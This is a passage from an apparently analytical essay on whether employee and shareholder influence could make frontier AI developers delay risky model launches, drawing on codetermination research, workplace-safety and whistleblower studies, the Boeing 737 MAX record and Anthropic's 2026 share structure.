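Shareholders who would give up profit to protect strangers don't need a stakeholder mandate to do so. In *The Moral Preferences of Investors*, Bonnefon, Landier and colleagues (2022) auctioned shares in simple companies that gave money to charity or took it away. Participants would pay about $0.70 more for a share if the company gave an extra dollar per share to charity. Taken literally, this is a λ of 0.7, well above the 0.3 at which shareholders would delay the launch in the worked example without a rival.

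But participants offered just as much when the charity would get the money whether or not they bought the share. They apparently cared more about owning a good company than about whether they had changed anything. An investor like this might sell her shares in a reckless AI developer to someone with fewer scruples and feel she had done her part, even if the developer went ahead with the launch. The auction also involved only small sums, so it is weak evidence of what she would do if a vote to delay put a large part of her savings at risk.

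In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) offered people money to agree to the killing of laboratory mice. Some people decided alone about one mouse. Others decided in groups of eight, and all eight of the group's mice died if even one member agreed. People were more willing to agree in the groups, where each could assume that someone else would agree anyway.

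AI developers are in a similar position if a release by any one of them would give criminals what they need. Each board can tell itself that holding back would save nobody. Inside a company, requiring every director's consent for a launch could have the opposite effect, because each director would know that she could stop it and couldn't blame the others if she didn't.

### Money, rivals and reputation

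The students in Armstrong's experiment earned nothing by defending Panalba, whereas a chief executive who owns 1% of the developer in the worked example would lose $24m by delaying the launch. He might therefore launch despite a stakeholder duty like the one that persuaded students.

Repeated dealings, however, should make even directors who care only about profit more cautious than the 79% of groups that fought the ban. The players met once and had assurances that the scandal would blow over, whereas an AI developer releases several models a year and needs customers, regulators and staff to trust it each time.

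The right decision in the Panalba case was also unusually easy because patients would have switched to safe substitutes and a recall had the lowest total cost of the five options. If a rival were about to launch an equally dangerous AI model, directors with a duty to everyone could reasonably disagree about whether to delay their own company's model.

An AI developer could run a more realistic version of the experiment by giving several panels of directors and employees the test results from a past release, with the names and some details changed, and assigning each panel a different duty. The panels would still have no money at stake, but they would see the sort of evidence that a real board sees.

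## Natural experiments with workers on company boards

The students who played Upjohn's board had 45 minutes and no money at stake, but workers in much of Europe have elected directors to real boards for decades. These directors vote on large investments and help choose the managers. Economists have mainly studied their effects on pay, investment and profit. Hardly any of this research measures harm to people outside the company.

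### Why simple comparisons mislead

Norwegian workers tend to earn more and have steadier pay at companies that have worker directors. In *Do Employees Benefit from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?* (2020), Blandhol, Mogstad and colleagues used records of about 1.5 million workers and 128,000 companies from 2004 to 2014. Employees who moved from a company without worker directors to one with them gained 4% in pay, compared with colleagues who moved between two companies without them. Those who moved in the opposite direction lost about 3%. When a company's value added (its revenue minus the cost of its inputs) fell by 10%, wages fell by 0.9% at companies without worker directors but only 0.2% at companies with them.

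Companies with worker directors pay their staff more and protect them better from bad years, but these advantages disappeared once Blandhol and colleagues accounted for company size and union membership. Companies with worker directors are also much larger and more unionised, and such companies pay more and protect their staff better whoever sits on the board.

An AI developer that already worries about safety may be the most willing to give its staff a board seat. If it then released its models more cautiously than its rivals, it would be easy to credit the worker director, who might have had nothing to do with it. Researchers can adjust for differences they can measure, such as company size, but tax records don't show how much a chief executive worries about accidents.

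Norwegian workers gain the right to elect directors when their company reaches a certain size. Companies just below and just above that size should otherwise be much alike, so if worker directors raise pay, wages should jump at the cut-off. Blandhol and colleagues found that the share of companies with worker directors jumps there, but wages don't. They also followed companies that added worker directors in different years and found no significant change in pay afterwards. Few if any of the companies' other outcomes changed either.

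A Norwegian worker can therefore expect a raise of about 4% from moving to a company with worker directors, but little or nothing if her current employer adds them. The second result is more relevant to proposals for a staff board seat at an AI developer, because they would add the seat to an existing company.

### The German reform of 1994

For decades, German law required nearly every stock corporation, however small, to let workers elect a third of its supervisory board. Most of these companies are unlisted. In 1994 the centre-right government wanted to abolish the rule for companies with up to 500 employees, but the Social Democrats, who controlled the upper house, wanted to keep it. In late May they agreed that existing companies would keep their worker directors permanently, while companies incorporated on or after 10 August 1994 would not have any unless they grew past 500 employees.

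The cutoff made worker representation on boards close to randomly assigned. A company founded in July 1994 and one founded in September faced the same economy and much the same law, but workers elected a third of the older company's board and none of the younger one's. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) compared companies founded before and after the cutoff.

The comparison would fail if founders had delayed incorporating until the new law took effect to avoid worker directors. They had only weeks of warning, and Jäger and colleagues found no sudden rise in new stock corporations after the cut-off. Older companies couldn't avoid the requirement by dissolving and registering again as new stock corporations. Some of their shareholders challenged the arbitrary date in court, but Germany's Constitutional Court upheld it in 2014.

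The reform changed who sat on boards. Among listed companies with up to 500 employees, workers held 29.9% of the seats at firms incorporated before 1994 and 3.0% at those incorporated later.

The main sample contains 229 stock corporations founded within two years of the cut-off. Jäger and colleagues also used 12,639 limited liability companies founded in the same period, whose rules did not change. They subtracted the difference between older and younger limited liability companies, which might reflect the business cycle, from the difference between older and younger stock corporations. The table gives the results, adjusted for industry and year. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the standard errors.

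| Outcome | Estimated effect of worker directors | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Pay, compared with what the same people would earn elsewhere | +1% | −2% to +4% |
| Workers' share of value added | −3 points | −10 to +3 points |
| Value added per worker | +6% | −15% to +32% |
| Fixed assets per worker | +64% | 0% to +167% |
| Value added as a share of sales (higher means less outsourcing) | 0 points | −12 to +13 points |
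| Share of staff in easily outsourced jobs, such as cleaning | 0 points | −3 to +3 points |
| Profit before interest, tax and depreciation, as a share of revenue | 0 points | −3 to +3 points |
| Net profit as a share of total assets | −1 point | −3 to +2 points |

The estimate for pay is the most precise. Worker directors might have raised pay by a few percent, but almost certainly not by the 10% to 20% that separates American union members from other workers. They also didn't get staff a larger share of the company's success. Pay was about 0.7% higher at companies where value added per worker was 10% higher, and this hardly differed between companies with and without worker directors.

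Companies with worker directors had more fixed assets per worker, including buildings, machines and patents. This contradicts a 1979 prediction by Michael Jensen and William Meckling, who warned that workers who gained control of a company would start "eating it up" by turning its assets into income for themselves, so that investors would stop supplying capital. The size of the effect is very uncertain, and other versions of the calculation put it between 56% and 80%, but a large fall in investment looks unlikely.

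Berthold Huber, a worker representative on the supervisory board of Siemens, said that shared governance focuses on securing a company's long-term future through investment and innovation. A less flattering explanation is that worker directors help managers retain money that shareholders would rather receive as dividends. The data do not include dividends, so they can't distinguish between the two explanations. At an AI developer, worker directors who behaved the same way might vote for more data centres, which would not make the next model safer to release.

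Profits did not change detectably, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a substantial fall. In the younger stock corporations, earnings before interest, tax and depreciation were about 10% of revenue. The estimated range extends down to a fall of 3 percentage points, about a third of that margin.

Some early findings also weakened after revision. In a 2019 draft, Jäger and colleagues reported that worker directors raised value added per worker by 16% to 21% and value added as a share of sales by 16 percentage points, which suggested much less outsourcing. In the final version, which used a different sample, the effect on outsourcing was close to zero and the effect on productivity was small and uncertain. With data on a few hundred companies, researchers can rule out large effects on pay but can estimate most other effects only roughly.

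### Finland's softer version

In 1991, Finland gave workers at companies with at least 150 employees a right to representation. Workers could ask for seats on the board or agree with their employer on another arrangement, such as an advisory council. In *Voice at Work*, Harju, Jäger and Schoefer (2025) compared companies above and below the threshold before and after the law took effect. They sorted companies by size in 1988, so a company could not change groups by shrinking to avoid the law.

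Labour productivity rose at the companies the law covered, and they dismissed fewer people during the recession that followed. According to Harju and colleagues, other measures of job quality improved slightly at most, and employees were no less likely to leave voluntarily. The Finnish evidence doesn't support the idea, suggested by Hirschman's theory, that people who can complain effectively have less need to quit. A further reform in 2008, which introduced shop-floor representation, had more limited effects.

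Board seats can explain only part of these results. Workers took seats at about 15% of the covered companies and negotiated advisory panels or regular meetings with top managers at another 40%, according to VoxEU's *worker representation worker welfare and firm performance*. The remaining 45% had no new representation, mostly because employers opposed it. The estimates average over all these companies, so if the law affected only those that added representation, its effect there was nearly twice the estimate.

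The Finnish law mostly changed what managers and workers told each other, and gave workers few new votes. It is evidence for letting an AI developer's staff show test results to senior managers, even if staff have no vote on the launch. But productivity measures only what a company produces for its owners, workers and customers, and the same conversations could help a developer launch a dangerous model sooner.

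### Small effects in most places

Jäger and Schoefer (2026), in *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, conclude that codetermination has moderate effects, neither raising wages dramatically nor driving away investment. They draw partly on a review they wrote with Shakked Noy, which combined studies of individual companies with a cross-country test of ten major reforms in 14 European democracies between 1960 and 2019. For each reform, they compared the country that made the change with a weighted mix of countries that had not. They found no significant effect on wage growth, labour's share of income, productivity growth or growth in GDP per person. The margins of error were wide because there were only ten reforms and many other events affect a country in the decade after a reform.

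Jäger and Schoefer co-wrote the German study, the Finnish study and the review, so these are not three independent sources. The Norwegian researchers separately reached a similar conclusion about wages. Worker directors in Norway sit on the main board and are closer to daily management than those in Germany. In 2025, Mina, Moschella and Tiedtke also found similar results for large French companies that had been required to add worker directors. The French evidence is useful because unions and managers there are much more hostile to each other than those in Germany or Finland.

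Owners don't seem to find codetermination very costly either. If they did, many companies would stop hiring just below the size at which the law applies, but Jäger and Schoefer report no clustering there. Yet employers in Finland often blocked worker representation when they could. They may have overestimated its cost or disliked sharing authority even when it cost little.

### Worker directors and risk

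If worker directors make companies more cautious, their companies might go bankrupt less often. Jäger and colleagues tested this in a database of German companies. About half of those founded around the 1994 cut-off still existed 20 years later. Stock corporations founded before the cut-off were slightly more likely to survive their first five years than those founded after it, but this difference was not significantly different from the one among limited liability companies, and it disappeared among companies that lasted more than five years. This is good causal evidence against a very large effect on survival, though it could easily miss a modest one.

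Other studies have examined German companies around the threshold of 2,000 employees, where workers' share of the supervisory board rises from a third to a half. Lin, Schmid and Xuan (2018) found in *Employee Representation and Financial Leverage* that companies with more worker directors borrowed more because banks offered them better terms. They argue that banks and workers both want stable companies that can pay their bills, whereas shareholders may prefer to take more risk. In the 2019 draft on smaller German companies, Jäger and colleagues found no change in borrowing and a fall in interest costs too small to distinguish from chance.

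Kim, Maug and Schneider (2018), in *Labor Representation in Governance as an Insurance Mechanism*, studied layoffs during industry downturns. Skilled employees were better protected if workers held half of the board seats, and in effect they accepted wages about 3% lower in return. Unskilled workers were not protected. A worker director may therefore look after the staff who are best represented without doing much for other employees, let alone people outside the company.

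Both studies support causal claims, but less firmly than the 1994 reform does. A company can cross the 2,000-employee line in either direction by hiring or cutting staff, but it can't change when it was founded. All the companies compared had some worker directors, so the results concern extra seats rather than the first few.

The findings fit the earlier prediction that employees will resist a launch that could bankrupt their company. Even that protection is uncertain, because a company that uses its better credit to borrow more may end up no safer.

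Research on social responsibility is more relevant to the interests of outsiders, but it is mostly correlational. Scholz and Vitols (2019), in *Board-Level Codetermination*, reported that German companies with stronger worker representation were more likely to adopt substantive policies, such as targets for cutting pollution. Large, unionised companies may adopt such policies anyway, the same problem that made the simple comparison in Norway unreliable. Adopting a target also doesn't guarantee that a company will meet it, and the companies that signed the Business Roundtable's statement didn't behave any better afterwards. None of the studies that use a legal cut-off to identify the effect of worker directors measures emissions, product recalls or injuries to the public.

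### Little power or little disagreement

Worker directors may change little because other directors can outvote them. If staff elect three of nine directors, those three need the support of two of the other six to win a vote. If staff elect only one, that director's vote is decisive only when the other eight are evenly split. Germany's largest unions opposed the 1950s rule giving workers one-third of board seats because they thought it favoured owners too much.

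Alternatively, worker directors may rarely want anything that shareholders don't. They owe a legal duty to the company, not just to the people who elected them, and they have a reputation for moderation. In a survey from the 1980s, German companies generally accepted them and valued their knowledge of the business. Votes on supervisory boards are often unanimous, but this doesn't prove that worker directors and shareholders want the same things. A worker director who expects to lose may vote with the majority, and managers may change a proposal before the vote to get her support.

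Pay is a better test, because workers usually want it to be higher than shareholders do. If worker directors had much power, pay should be higher at companies that have them. German unions often negotiate pay for a whole industry, which leaves individual boards less to decide, but Jäger and colleagues found no effect even in industries where such agreements were less common.

Workers may also gain more power when they hold more seats, though the evidence is weak. A 1951 law gave workers half the seats on the supervisory boards of large mining, iron and steel companies, and Jan Svejnar estimated in 1981 that it raised wages there by about 6%. However, he compared whole industries, and these industries may have differed from the others for reasons unrelated to their boards.

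Worker directors probably have some influence where shareholders don't strongly object. Companies with worker directors have much more capital, which would be odd if those directors had no effect. In the 2019 draft, Jäger and colleagues also found that worker directors led to supervisory boards with more women and fewer people with noble titles. The makeup of the management those boards appointed shifted in the same direction, but by less.

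This suggests that a minority of worker directors would seldom stop an AI developer's launch by voting against it. If they wanted the launch as much as shareholders did, they would not oppose it. In the worked example, waiting three months costs $4bn, which shareholders would certainly notice, so worker directors who wanted to wait would probably lose, as they seem to on pay. They might have more success asking for another week of tests, which would cost about $0.3bn at the same rate.

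It still matters which explanation is right, because the remedies are nearly opposite. If staff want to wait but lack power, they need more seats or a rule that dangerous releases require the consent of most worker directors. If staff agree with shareholders, more seats would only add to the majority for launching, and the developer would do better to give those seats to people without a stake in the launch. A developer could investigate this cheaply by asking employees anonymously, before each release, whether they would go ahead. If nearly all would, electing some of them to the board is unlikely to delay releases.

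A worker director might still affect a launch by telling the board what she knows, which could protect outsiders in the same way as an engineer's report of a broken safeguard. Her seat guarantees that someone chosen by the staff hears the discussion and can contradict management's account of the tests. She can do this without allies on the board, but only if her colleagues tell her about bad test results.

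Jäger and Schoefer suggest that the effects are also small because European workers already have other ways to be heard. Many managers consult their staff informally, and unions and labour law deal with some of the problems that worker directors might otherwise solve. An American AI developer has no works council and usually no union, so a board seat could make more difference there, or it could achieve less without the support of those institutions. In German industries where works councils were common, worker directors appeared to raise pay by about 4%, while in industries where councils were rarer they appeared to lower it by 2%. But this was one of seven such comparisons, and neither estimate is clearly different from zero.

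### How far the evidence carries over

The companies behind the German results were not much like a frontier developer. A typical one had around 50 or 60 employees. About a fifth of the younger stock corporations worked in information and communication, but Jäger and colleagues left out scientific research companies because German law exempts organisations with mainly scientific aims from the rule. A worker director at a firm of 50 people probably knows everyone in it, but one at a company with 5,000 staff would depend on others to tell her what the safety tests found.

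A bigger difference is that an AI developer's staff may own a large block of its shares. Only about 12% of the stock corporations in the 2019 draft were listed, and their ordinary workers probably owned very little of them. Their worker directors represented people who lived on wages. Evidence that German worker directors favour long-term investment over quick returns may therefore not apply to directors elected by staff who are waiting to sell their shares.

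The lack of an effect on pay is also weak evidence about whether worker directors affect safety. A director might lose every argument about wages and still persuade the board to fix a dangerous product, because shareholders would often want it fixed too.

Serious accidents are too rare for these methods to detect small changes in them. Suppose researchers follow 115 companies with worker directors and 115 without them for 20 years, and all of the companies survive. If 1% of companies without worker directors have a serious accident each year and worker directors halve that rate, the researchers should expect about 23 accidents in the companies without worker directors and 12 in those with them. That difference is barely large enough to distinguish from chance. If the starting rate is 0.1%, they should expect about two accidents in the first group and one in the second, and would learn almost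 nothing about whether worker directors affect the accident rate.

Less severe harms happen often enough to measure. The 1994 cut-off still separates German companies with worker directors from otherwise similar ones without them, and researchers could match both groups to records of product recalls, pollution fines and injuries. The comparison would show whether worker directors protect people outside the company, but not whether they would do so if they held shares that a launch would make more valuable.

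## Studies of worker voice and harm in other industries

Most research on worker voice and safety concerns workers who are themselves exposed to the hazards they report, such as a miner who may save his own life by reporting a weak roof. An engineer who reports a flaw in an aircraft mostly protects passengers, and she may delay a product that her salary depends on. Staff at an AI developer are closer to the engineer's position, because most victims of a dangerous model would be strangers to them.

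### Coal mines

The United Mine Workers of America has campaigned for safer mines since 1890. Its members run safety committees that carry out their own inspections and accompany federal inspectors. The union's contract with mine owners also won the committees the power to close a dangerous section of a mine in extreme cases. Yet most studies of the 1970s and 1980s found that union mines reported at least as many injuries as other mines.

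Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, used records from 2,645 underground mines between 1993 and 2010 to compare injuries per hour worked at union and non-union mines. She adjusted for each mine's size, age, productivity, mining method, district, past injuries and past safety penalties. She also compared injury rates before and after a mine's union status changed.

| Outcome | Union mines compared with non-union mines | Mines that changed status: union years compared with non-union years |
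|---|---|---|
| Deaths | −65% | −62% |
| Traumatic injuries, such as fractures, burns and amputations | −24% | −10% (not statistically significant) |
| All injuries | +15% | +21% |
| Other injuries, such as strains | +35% | +38% |

Union mines recorded fewer deaths and serious injuries than non-union mines but more minor injuries. Unions are unlikely to prevent serious injuries while causing minor ones. Morantz attributes the pattern to differences in reporting. Non-union miners leave many minor injuries unreported, perhaps because they fear their employer, while some unions may encourage doubtful claims. Deaths and severed fingers are hard to hide. As this explanation predicts, union mines compared best with non-union mines on deaths, slightly less well on traumatic injuries and worst on minor ones.

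The same problem would affect a comparison of AI developers. A company whose staff feel safe reporting near-misses will record more of them, so a regulator that ranked developers by how many incidents they report might penalise the most careful one.

The estimates for serious harm are imprecise. The 95% ranges are 14% to 32% fewer traumatic injuries and 29% to 83% fewer deaths. The range for deaths is wide because the mines had only 353 in 18 years. Union miners were also older and may have been more experienced, which Morantz could not adjust for at individual mines. But dangerous mines are probably more likely to unionise, which would make the benefit look smaller. The mines that changed union status should help with both problems, but Morantz puts little weight on them because there were only 164, and more than half had a major disruption, such as a change of owner, at about the same time.

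Unions were associated with fewer serious injuries mainly in larger mines and mainly after 1998. In the smallest quarter of mines, traumatic injuries were no less common with a union. Morantz suggests that small mines struggle to run an active safety committee and that the union needed years to train its members. If so, an AI developer that set up a staff safety committee might see little benefit until the members had learned what to look for.

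### Union elections

American workers usually form a union by winning a majority in a workplace election. Researchers can compare workplaces where the union narrowly won with those where it narrowly lost, much as Jäger and colleagues compared German companies founded just before and after the 1994 cut-off.

Li, Rohlin and Singleton (2022), in *Labor Unions and Workplace Safety*, made this comparison with federal accident records. Unions had no detectable effect on the average accident rate. They appeared to lower the rate in workplaces that were already fairly safe, with fewer than two cases per 100 full-time workers a year, but the results for dangerous workplaces were inconclusive.

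This seems to contradict the mining study, but the two measured different things. The accident records combine serious and minor cases, so an unchanged average could conceal fewer accidents and better reporting. Morantz would have concluded that unions made mines more dangerous if she had looked only at total injuries. Winning an election also doesn't guarantee a contract, let alone the power to shut down part of a workplace, and a union that barely wins may be weak. The coal miners' union, by contrast, had decades of practice and a federal agency devoted to mines. Part of the difference in mines may also come from something Morantz couldn't measure.

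An earlier draft by the same researchers, *Labor Unions and Occupational Safety* (2017), followed factories before and after union elections. Where the union won, cases serious enough to cause lost or restricted work fell from 8.8 per 100 full-time workers in the election year to 5.7 five years later. They also fell where the union lost. The draft suggests that the threat of a union was enough to make managers improve safety. But it had no comparison group of factories without elections, and injury rates were falling across American manufacturing anyway.

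Besides reporting, differences between union and non-union workers also make unions look bad in simple comparisons. Alejandro Donado followed individual workers over time and found that about 40% of the gap in non-fatal injuries between the two groups disappeared once he accounted for fixed differences between individuals. He still found no sign that unions reduced such injuries.

The evidence that unions increase safety inspections is clearer. In *Effects of Union Certification on Workplace-Safety Enforcement*, Sojourner and Yang compared narrow union election wins with narrow losses among 31,052 workplaces. A union victory led to about seven extra inspections a year per 1,000 workplaces, against an average of 30. The whole increase came from inspections that followed complaints. When inspectors visited, a union representative was 27 percentage points more likely to accompany them, and the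 inspectors cited more violations.

One statistical check suggested that employers or unions may have influenced the outcomes of some very close votes, but Sojourner and Yang found similar results after leaving out the closest ones. They could not reliably tell whether the extra inspections prevented injuries.

### Protection from dismissal

An American employer can generally fire someone for any reason or none. Starting in the 1970s, state courts made an exception for employees who had claimed compensation for an injury or reported wrongdoing. Fifteen states had adopted it in some form by 1980, and 42 had by 1990.

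Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2022), in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, compared injury rates in states that had adopted an exception to at-will employment protecting workers from retaliatory firing with rates in states that had not yet done so. Injuries fell by 11% to 13% after adoption. The drop appeared within a year and lasted several years, and employers complied better with safety rules. Because states adopted the exception at different times, a national trend cannot easily explain these changes.

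Laws passed by state legislatures worked less well than the court-made exception. Statutes protecting workers who file compensation claims had no measurable effect on average, and the benefit of statutes protecting whistleblowers was uncertain. Johnson and colleagues found larger reductions in states where employers faced heavy penalties. The court-made exception let employees sue for punitive damages, which can be very large, whereas the federal workplace-safety law imposed no fine on employers who retaliated. An AI developer's promise not to punish critics resembles the weaker statutes unless breaking it is expensive.

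The exception also reduced injuries more at unionised employers. Legal protection and collective voice therefore seem to reinforce each other, possibly because unions tell their members about their rights and help them file claims.

Laws that protect speech may also reduce workplace injuries. *Safe to Talk, Safe to Work*, by Konstantinos Bozos and co-authors, examines state laws against lawsuits meant to silence critics. Injury rates fell at workplaces in states that adopted such laws, relative to the same companies' workplaces elsewhere. The reductions were larger in industries where employees change jobs easily, which supports Hirschman's idea that the threat of exit strengthens voice.

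All of these studies measure harm to workers. At Boeing, the people in danger were mostly passengers.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

After the two 737 MAX crashes that led to the lawsuit against Boeing's directors, investigators compiled an unusually detailed record of what the company's staff had known. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that it was climbing too steeply. The transport committee of the House of Representatives investigated for 18 months, and its Democratic majority published a report in September 2020.

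According to the committee, the first clear warning came in 2012, when a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond after MCAS activated by mistake. He judged that the outcome would have been catastrophic. Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would react within four seconds. It did not give the test result to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had to approve the aircraft.

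In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues by email whether the 737 MAX was vulnerable if a single sensor failed. It was, but Boeing did not change the design. The engineer was one of the Boeing employees who check the company's work on the FAA's behalf, but the question did not reach the agency.

By November 2016, Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, had persuaded the FAA to leave the MCAS software out of the pilots' manual. That month he told a colleague that MCAS was "running rampant" in the simulator and that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. He didn't correct the mistake, and two months later he reminded the FAA to keep MCAS out of the manual. A jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022.

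Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the Boeing 737 MAX, worried that workers were exhausted and production errors were rising. In June 2018, four months before the first crash, he urged the head of the 737 programme to stop the production line, but it kept running. Investigators later disagreed about whether a manufacturing fault contributed to the second crash, so his warning may have concerned a separate danger.

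Boeing had strong commercial reasons not to listen. Airbus had already launched a more efficient rival. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1m per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training before they could fly the MAX, and drawing attention to MCAS might have led the FAA to require that training. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of responding employees who did checks for the FAA said they had experienced potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

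The committee blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, concealment by its managers and very weak oversight by the FAA. It described cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own technical experts. In 2021 the Transportation Department's inspector general concluded that the FAA had not fully understood MCAS when it certified the aircraft. An engineer who bypassed her managers and went to the FAA might therefore have found it poorly prepared to act.

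An expert panel appointed by the FAA reported in 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the unit doing these checks and reduced the opportunities for retaliation. But managers could still retaliate when they set pay or decided whom to furlough in a downturn.

Some of the people who knew most about the 737 MAX helped keep information from the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Giving staff a voice would have helped only if those people had wanted to use it. Boeing's engineers and machinists both had unions that had been through long strikes, but bargaining over pay gave those unions no part in decisions about what to tell the FAA.

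### A board seat for the machinists

In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted the bolts that held it. The machinists' union representing the people who build the aircraft was about to negotiate a new contract. Its local president, Jon Holden, said he would ask for a seat on Boeing's board, arguing that the workforce had to help save the company from its own management.

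About 33,000 machinists went on strike that September and stayed out for more than seven weeks. Their union had enough power to halt production and won a pay rise of 38% over four years, but it did not win a board seat, though most members had gone on strike over pay.

A machinist on Boeing's board might have prevented the second 737 MAX crash. The directors had more than four months after the first crash, in October 2018, to press Boeing to ground the aircraft. Ed Pierson, a former manager at the 737 factory, wrote to the chief executive during that period, and a worker director who had heard from Pierson could have asked difficult questions.

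A machinists' representative on Boeing's board would have needed to know about MCAS, which engineers, not machinists, designed. She would also have had to persuade directors who trusted management, and to accept a halt in production that could put her own members out of work. The studies of worker directors and pay give little reason to think she could have won a vote.

Nobody can rerun the Boeing case with a different board. The case is also hard to generalize from. Investigators read the company's emails because two aircraft had crashed. Large engineering projects probably all produce worried emails, but nobody collects them from projects that turned out well. Without those emails, it is impossible to say how often such warnings are right, or how often a director who acted on them would delay a safe product.

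### Employees who expose fraud

Research on corporate fraud covers hundreds of companies, so it provides more evidence about who speaks up. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read roughly 800 news articles per case to identify who first brought the problem to light.

| Who revealed the fraud | Share of cases |
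|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Regulators outside the financial markets | 13% |
| The media | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| The Securities and Exchange Commission | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |

In a study by Dyck and colleagues, employees revealed nearly six times as many frauds as shareholders, who had money at stake but could not see inside the company. Employees, they note, often learn about a fraud simply by doing their jobs. The share of frauds that employees revealed may be even higher, because a journalist's story can begin with an employee's secret tip. But the study counts only frauds that came to light, and employees presumably knew about many others and kept quiet.

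Rewards made a large difference. Under the False Claims Act, someone who reveals a fraud against the American government can receive 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. Successful claimants in the sample received $46.7m on average. Frauds against the government are common in healthcare, where it pays many of the bills. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% in other industries. The gap remained after adjustments for other differences between industries, though healthcare workers may also be more willing to speak up for reasons the data do not capture.

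Workers who spoke up without a reward usually ended up worse off. Among whistleblowers who gave their names, 82% said they had been fired, pushed out or given significantly different duties. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave whistleblowers new protection, but Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that it had any effect. This fits the evidence from workplace injuries that weak protection achieves little.

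The engineer in the worked example stands to gain about $240,000 from her warning but risks $2m of unvested equity. If she has a 50% chance of being fired, speaking leaves her about $760,000 worse off on average. A reward of 15% on a $50m recovery would be $7.5m. A one-in-ten chance of receiving it would be worth $750,000, which would make up almost all of the difference.

However, a scheme like this pays rewards from money that the government recovers after a fraud. If a warning about an AI model prevents an accident, there may be nothing to recover. A reward for preventing harm would need another source of money, such as fines for breaking safety rules. The rules would also need to be clear enough to prove that a company had broken them.

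Companies can also give employees a financial reason to stay silent. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting*, compared American companies accused of misreporting their accounts with other companies. The accused companies granted more stock options to ordinary staff during the misreporting. Accused companies that granted more options were less likely to face whistleblower allegations.

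An employee with options loses money if the truth lowers the share price, so the pattern is what one would expect if managers were buying silence, but it doesn't prove that they intended to. A company with an inflated share price may find options a cheap way to pay people, and well-paid staff may have fewer grievances. The intention hardly matters for deployment risk, because AI developers pay their staff heavily in equity for ordinary reasons, and this creates the same incentive to keep quiet, even without exit clauses like those OpenAI once used to threaten departing employees' equity.

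### When workers defend the product

In 1984 the Tobacco Institute, the American cigarette industry's lobbying group, set up a joint committee with five unions, including the one that represented cigarette workers. *Political Coalitions for Mutual Advantage* (Balbach, Barbeau and colleagues, 2005) reconstructs the committee's history from the industry's internal documents. The committee helped rally unions against higher cigarette taxes, which it presented as unfair to working people. It also opposed restrictions on smoking at work and argued that poor ventilation was the real problem with indoor air.

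Smoking harmed smokers and the people around them, but cigarette workers could lose their jobs if fewer people smoked, and their union used its influence to protect those jobs. The industry, rather than the workers, started the committee and paid for much of its work. If anything, this makes the case more relevant to AI, because a company that wants to resist regulation can seek out employees who agree with it and present their views to politicians as the voice of labour.

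The flight attendants' union took the opposite side from organised workers who depended on tobacco sales. It campaigned for the ban on smoking on American flights, where its members breathed other people's smoke all day.

Workers exposed to a hazard do not always oppose it, however. Jessica van Horssen's *A Town Called Asbestos* (2016) is a history of a Quebec town built around an enormous asbestos mine. In 1949 its miners went on strike, partly to demand protection from the dust. In later decades, as other countries turned against asbestos, many people in the town defended the industry even though it was making them ill. The town had no other large employer. The asbestos also went to builders and factory workers around the world, who had no say in the town's decisions.

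### What made voice protective

Worker voice worked best when the workers were in danger. This conclusion rests on comparing very different cases, so it is weaker than the individual findings about injuries. It fits both the coal miners and the flight attendants, but the case of the asbestos miners shows how dependence on a single employer can override this pattern. AI researchers can usually find another job more easily than a miner in a company town, but a release rarely puts them in more danger than anyone else, and corporate governance reform is unlikely to change that.

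Expertise let employees notice problems that shareholders and regulators missed, but it did not make them speak up. Boeing's pilots and engineers had the expertise they needed. AI developers' staff probably have it too, at least while people still read the test results, so they are unlikely to need more.

The evidence is strongest for protection from dismissal, because states adopted it at different times and injuries fell soon afterwards. The protection has to carry a serious penalty for employers who violate it. A responsive regulator also matters, because a complaint is much more useful if it leads to an inspection. Congress or a state legislature could provide both for AI developers without giving employees a vote on releases. Nobody has tested whether people whose own safety is not at stake would use these rights as readily as injured workers did.

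## Control of frontier AI developers and the release decisions made under it

Anthropic's employees got a class of voting shares in 2026 without striking, unlike Boeing's machinists, who ended a strike without the board seat they had asked for. The shares don't let employees vote on releases. Anthropic created the shares as part of its plan to go public, which it set out on 26 October in its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It amended the filing a week later, and trading on Nasdaq began on 19 November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). At the offer price of $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.5tn, including shares it had promised but not yet issued.

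### Anthropic's five classes of shares

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
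| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | "Certain limited matters" | No |

General votes are open to ordinary shareholders and cover matters such as the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose, but not model launches.

Class F is a single share. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use it, so any four of them can decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, therefore needs the votes of three other founders, who could include his sister Daniela, the company's president. If the founders can't form a majority, the share follows the split among Class A votes, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Public shareholders could then decide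 the matter.

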